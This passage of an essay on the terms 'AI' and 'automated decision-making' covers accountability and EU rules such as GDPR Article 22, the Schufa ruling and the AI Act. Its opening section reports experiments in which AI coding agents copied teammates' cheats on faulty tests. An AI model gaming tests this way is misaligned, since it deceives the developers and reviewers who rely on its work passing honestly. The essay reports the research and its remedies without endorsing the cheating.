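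Agents then copied the cheating they saw. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Catching the cheats reduced the copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that later saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

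The results do not hold for every model. About 16,000 of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. How often such cheating starts in ordinary use is unknown.

Vaid's agents did what their instructions prohibited, and nobody had decided that they should. The manifesto's description of a model that people define and a machine carries out does not fit them. Spielkamp's example of an automated car does not resolve this objection, because the car learns to recognise obstacles and so gets better at what its developers want.

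The 2019 definition fits this case better because it treats the specific use of software as part of the system. The same model, with the same weights, behaved well alone and badly in a team. People had also created the conditions for the bad behavior by using a faulty test, making a pass the standard for acceptance, and telling the agents so.

### Answering for unplanned behaviour

Many AI safety researchers conclude that holding the people behind a system to account is not enough, and that somebody also has to test and constrain what the system does. Müller and Spielkamp cite the Alignment Project, a research programme backed by the British and Canadian governments, which expects today's methods of training and controlling AI to be insufficient for future systems. Vaid recommends that developers test agents in groups, where the agents can see one another's graded work, because tests on single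 agents miss the effect. Asking who commissioned the agents, and why, would not have uncovered it either.

For this work "AI" has an advantage, at least when it means systems that learn, because it separates software whose behaviour developers have to discover by testing from software whose rules they can read. "ADM" covers both the bank's two rules and a neural network. That suits the refused applicant, for whom the refusal is the same either way, but an engineer who has to find out what the software will do next needs to distinguish them.

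Scholars have long disputed whether people remain responsible for machine behaviour they did not plan, a problem often called the "responsibility gap". *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) gives an overview. Some scholars regard even self-learning algorithms as mere human tools. Stahl suggests that machines could be "quasi-responsible". Others would give them legal personhood, a proposal that has met much opposition. Nyholm treats what a machine does as a collaboration that people remain responsible for because they start, supervise and manage it.

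*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) offers a simpler solution by separating agency from responsibility. An employer who hires carelessly can be liable for harm an employee causes, even if the employer neither ordered nor wanted it. A company that used Vaid's agents would be in a similar position. It would have chosen the agents, the tests and the rule for accepting code, though not the cheating, and after Vaid's results it could hardly call the cheating unforeseeable. People would also have to carry out Vaid's remedies, which are to accept code only after it has passed hidden tests and to make sure that warnings from honest agents reach the team before then.

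Spielkamp's conclusion that people always bear the responsibility, and machines never do, therefore still holds, but his explanation for it does not always apply. The Austrian job service was responsible because it had decided whom to support, whereas the company with the cheating agents would be responsible for failing to take enough care.

Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this stops happening when people treat the risk of extinction as categorically more important than present harm. Vaid's experiments do not depend on ranking extinction risk above present harm.

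### The expectations of 2019

AlgorithmWatch doubted in the *Atlas* that the excitement about the term "AI" would last long, since earlier waves had passed. But it did last, and the public argument about AI grew much larger after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The *Atlas* also said it was agreed that the AI of its day was very far from human capability. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean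 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The doubt about the term's future made "AI" look like a passing fashion, but it mattered little to the argument, because a word can be vague and still last. The remark about capability mattered more because it supported the view that "intelligence" exaggerates what machines can do. That view is now much weaker. The separate claim that the word suggests intentions is unaffected, because a proof does not show that Claude wanted anything.

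The complaint about superintelligence also relied on the remark. In 2019 one could call the subject a distraction partly because it seemed remote. Müller and Spielkamp no longer argue that way, and write that highly capable models already need urgent governance. The points about responsibility and simple software never depended on how capable AI was, since even a table of points can refuse a Finnish customer credit.

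### Later usage

AlgorithmWatch now uses both terms. In his 2023 article, Spielkamp still recommends speaking of ADM systems, but a note to the same article mentions AlgorithmWatch's plan for a "KI-Transparenzregister", a public register of AI systems in government ("KI" is German for "AI"). On its home page in November 2026, AlgorithmWatch names both "algorithms and Artificial Intelligence (AI)" in its mission, but describes its projects, positions and publications in terms of automated or algorithmic decision-making. In January 2026 it published guidelines for using generative AI responsibly. It probably uses "AI" too because the products and the EU's AI Act carry that name.

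Matzat, too, has used the term in a book title, *Handbuch Daten und KI im Journalismus* ("Handbook of Data and AI in Journalism"), which he edited with the data journalist Christina Elmer. In their introduction, Elmer and Matzat (2024) define "KI" as self-learning algorithmic systems that derive patterns from large amounts of data and apply them to new data. This is narrower than ADM because it leaves out handwritten rules. They discuss those under "automation", for example where newsrooms turn weather data or election results into articles by filling in prepared text modules.

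The title does not show that Matzat changed his mind, and the introduction contains a warning much like the one from 2019. Elmer and Matzat write that talk of "die KI", as if there were one AI, quickly creates a false impression. Newsrooms use many different systems, each trained for a particular task, and "KI" refers only to an ability these systems share, "at least so far". They advise saying which system one means and what its makers trained it for. That is easy with a program that transcribes interviews, but harder with the models they describe a page later, which can analyse and generate text, sound, pictures and video.

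## Which words German and EU rules adopted

EU law regulated automated decisions two decades before AlgorithmWatch existed. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated assessments of, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive and continues the rule in its Article 22, headed "Automated individual decision-making, including profiling". The EU published the GDPR on 4 May 2016, the day AlgorithmWatch announced its launch.

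The EU therefore cannot have taken the expression from AlgorithmWatch. AlgorithmWatch may have taken it from the EU, since the manifesto still used "algorithmic" decision making, while the 2019 texts use the GDPR's word, "automated".

Article 22 of the GDPR covers fewer cases than AlgorithmWatch's definition of ADM. It applies only if a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A loan officer who looks at a score and then makes up her own mind is part of an ADM system as AlgorithmWatch defines it, but Article 22 does not cover her decision. Where Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can still contest it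 and demand that a human step in.

### Contacts with lawmakers and officials

On 29 January 2019, AlgorithmWatch presented its survey *Automating Society* in the European Parliament, at the invitation of three members from different political groups, Liisa Jaakonsaari, Julia Reda and Michał Boni. The Bertelsmann Foundation, its partner in the survey, also funded the organisation through its "Ethics of Algorithms" project. Later, Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency paid for an AlgorithmWatch guidebook on automated decision-making and discrimination. So politicians and officials knew the term, but a little over two years after the event in Parliament, the European Commission proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Act".

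The German government had also chosen the term "artificial intelligence" for its strategy of November 2018, which counted automated proofs, expert systems, machine learning, robotics and human-machine interaction as AI. AlgorithmWatch noted in the *Atlas* that many passages of the strategy concerned automated decision-making, and urged the government to keep its promise to help scientists and civil society take part in the debate. Its recommended model was Elements of Artificial Intelligence, a free Finnish online course that almost 100,000 people had joined.

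The German government's Data Ethics Commission preferred the term "algorithmic systems" in its October 2019 report. It treated AI as one type of algorithmic system, because simpler programs raise many of the same ethical and legal questions. It sorted systems into five levels by the harm they could do, not by technique, and considered both software that supports human decisions and software that decides alone.

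That is close to what AlgorithmWatch had written in the *Atlas* six months earlier. But none of AlgorithmWatch's four founders was among the commission's sixteen members, and "algorithmic system" was already a common expression in law and computer science, so the commission more likely used the term independently. One founder, Zweig, did advise the German parliament, as a member of an inquiry commission whose name included "Künstliche Intelligenz" ("artificial intelligence").

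### Who decides on a Schufa score?

Schufa, the German credit agency, holds data on about 70 million people. Banks, landlords, phone companies and sometimes employers look at its scores, according to Langenbucher's *The European Court of Justice Tightens the Requirements for Credit Scoring*.

In spring 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany started OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that asked people to donate their Schufa reports. More than 3,000 did. Journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the reports, which were not a representative sample. They found that some people had rather poor ratings even though Schufa held no negative information about them, and that versions of the score differed noticeably.

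The *Atlas* described a possible gap in the law. Schufa calculates the score but does not decide on the loan, so it could argue that Article 22 did not apply to it. The bank decides on the loan but cannot explain a score it did not calculate, so an applicant could ask both and learn very little.

A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court files after receiving negative information about her from Schufa. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

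The Court of Justice of the EU, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), held that it can. This was its first interpretation of Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. The judges went through the three conditions in turn:

- **A decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble includes measures that significantly affect people, and mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The judges found this broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
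- **Solely automated processing.** Nobody disputed that Schufa's software produced the score.
- **A significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

If a bank "draws strongly" on the score, the agency that calculates it is therefore making an automated decision. The judges also wanted to close a gap they saw in counting only the bank's refusal as the decision, since the agency would then not have to explain anything and the bank usually could not.

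Schufa's position had some merit. Two banks with different cutoffs can receive the same score and reach opposite decisions, although Schufa did the same thing for both. AlgorithmWatch's manifesto would even support Schufa, because the cutoff is part of the decision-making model, which belongs to the bank.

The judges looked instead at what happens to the applicant. This protects people better, but it makes Schufa's legal position depend on how its clients behave. Langenbucher reports that Schufa encouraged clients to consider enough other factors that the score would not be decisive. If a bank really does this, the score falls outside Article 22 again. The Austrian job service won its case in 2025 on similar grounds, because its advisers could override the software.

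The ruling did not end scoring in Germany. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that the Wiesbaden court still had to check whether German law contained a valid exception. The court had serious doubts because the German provision regulated how companies use a score but not how an agency calculates it. In February 2024 the German cabinet approved a new provision that would have permitted scoring but barred agencies from using home addresses, among other data. The governing coalition collapsed before parliament passed it.

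### What a credit agency has to explain

A second judgment concerned what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

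The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), said a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. Telling people how far different data would have changed the result may help. Svea Ekonomi, for example, could have told the Finnish applicant that it would have given him credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish.

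A company that wants to withhold material as a trade secret has to show it to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

Matzat argued in 2019 that publishing code does not make a system understandable. The judges later reached much the same view, but their source was guidelines that European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 and 2018. Under those guidelines, companies should explain their criteria simply and do not have to disclose the full algorithm.

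### How the AI Act defines AI

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system by a list of techniques, which included machine learning but also expert systems, other logic-based methods, and statistical methods. The software also had to pursue "human-defined objectives". Critics objected that the definition could cover a great deal of ordinary software, which is also Matzat's complaint about the word "AI".

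Parliament and the member states dropped the list. Under the final Act, adopted in 2024, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers" from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It may adapt once in use, but does not have to. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

The final definition no longer requires objectives to be human-defined, and allows for implicit ones. This fits a language model, which has no single specific purpose given to it by anyone, better than the manifesto's wording does. The definition also includes "autonomy", the quality that AlgorithmWatch criticized the use of the word "intelligence" for suggesting. The lawmakers meant only that a system can operate with some independence from human involvement.

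In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition. They exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions, as well as very simple predictions, such as using last year's average as a forecast. A rule-based expert system may still meet the definition if it draws its own conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded.

The guidelines' passage on linear and logistic regression is harder to apply. Logistic regression is a statistical method that calculates a probability from weighted factors, and lenders have long used it for credit scores. The guidelines place some uses of it outside the definition, yet the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. It is unclear how the two apply together to an agency that scores credit with a traditional regression model.

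### A benefits check and a credit score

In his essay, Matzat left open whether software for calculating unemployment benefits counts as ADM. The *Atlas* mentions a real project of this kind, the German employment agency's 3A1, which was to automate the processing of unemployment benefit applications. The government said the project covered only decisions in which the law leaves officials no discretion.

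Such a program might apply a single written rule that an applicant must have had at least twelve months of insured work in the past thirty. If it sends out refusals by itself, Article 22 applies, because a refusal of benefits has legal effects. The agency then needs a law that authorises the procedure. German administrative and social law does allow automated decisions, but according to the *Atlas* the software must recognise unusual cases and pass them to an official. The AI Act classes the assessment of claims for public benefits as high-risk only when an AI system does it, so the Act does not apply to this program, which infers nothing.

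Suppose an agency trains a neural network on old loans to calculate credit scores. The network is an AI system for a high-risk use. Whether Article 22 also applies depends on how much weight the bank gives the score.

| System | Article 22 GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits check with a written rule, no official involved | applies | does not apply |
| The same check, but an official genuinely decides | does not apply | does not apply |
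| Learned credit score that settles most cases | applies | applies, high-risk |
| Learned credit score that is one factor among several | does not apply | applies, high-risk |

The case in the second row is a problem for anyone who shares AlgorithmWatch's concerns. An official who sees a hundred recommended refusals a day may notice few of the mistakes, and the rule behind the recommendations may itself be unfair. The applicant can still rely on general data protection, administrative and equality law, but not on either of the special rules.

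In the last row, the AI Act gives more protection than the GDPR because a bank cannot avoid the Act's requirements by having an employee look at the file.

### Duties of those who use a system

The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. The 2021 proposal had called deployers "users", a word that many people would also apply to a customer. Most technical duties fall on providers. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and tell people that it is used to help make decisions about them.

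A person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can also demand that the deployer explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. The wording of this right is close to AlgorithmWatch's view because it describes the deployer as making the decision on the basis of the system's output.

The AI Act requires public authorities, and banks that use AI for credit scoring, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission's proposal contained no such duty. AlgorithmWatch and more than a hundred other organisations called for one in November 2021, and Parliament then added it to its version of the law. This is the best evidence that AlgorithmWatch influenced the Act, although it acted as part of a large coalition. The Act kept the term "artificial intelligence" in its name, which AlgorithmWatch had advised against.

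Public authorities must also enter their high-risk AI systems in an EU database. The *Atlas* had proposed a wider register that also covered simple software. For instance, the German employment agency's tool for calculating people's chances on the labour market would have to appear in the EU database only if it meets the Act's definition of AI.

The EU did write AlgorithmWatch's preferred term into a different law. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and food couriers, and regulates "automated decision-making systems". These are systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers, such as who gets a job, how much it pays and whose account the company blocks. The definition does not depend on the technique, so a one-line program that blocks every courier with a rating below 4.2 counts as such a system.

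The directive requires platforms to tell workers about these systems and to have people supervise and review their decisions. It does not allow software alone to close a worker's account. Its definition includes decision support, so it is closer to AlgorithmWatch's meaning than Article 22 is. AlgorithmWatch had worked on automated personnel management since 2018, and the *Atlas* asked what legal protection existed for people working through Uber, Foodora and Helpling. But the drafters could have taken the words "automated" and "decision" from the GDPR, so the shared term alone does not show that AlgorithmWatch influenced them.

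### Changes still under negotiation

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the Platform Work Directive into national law. For the AI Act, the German government drafted a bill that gives most of the supervision to the Federal Network Agency. This fits the *Atlas*, which favors extending the powers of existing authorities, though the agency usually regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways.

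Under the Act's original timetable, most high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. A compromise text described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The stated reason is that standards and guidance have been delayed.

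Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law meant to save businesses money. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the intended savings at five billion euros by 2029. According to the law firm Arendt, in *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, one amendment would let companies use automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if somebody could make the decision another way. A refused borrower could then no longer argue that automation was unnecessary because a clerk could have checked the application.

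EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among them had apparently removed the changes to the article's structure. That was in March, and negotiations continued for another seven months.

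The member states announced their common position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate a final text only after that. The old wording of Article 22 therefore still applies as of December 2026.

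The GDPR does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". The Digital Omnibus would probably add it, because one of its aims is to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. For this purpose, the Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), uses the AI Act's definition of "AI system".
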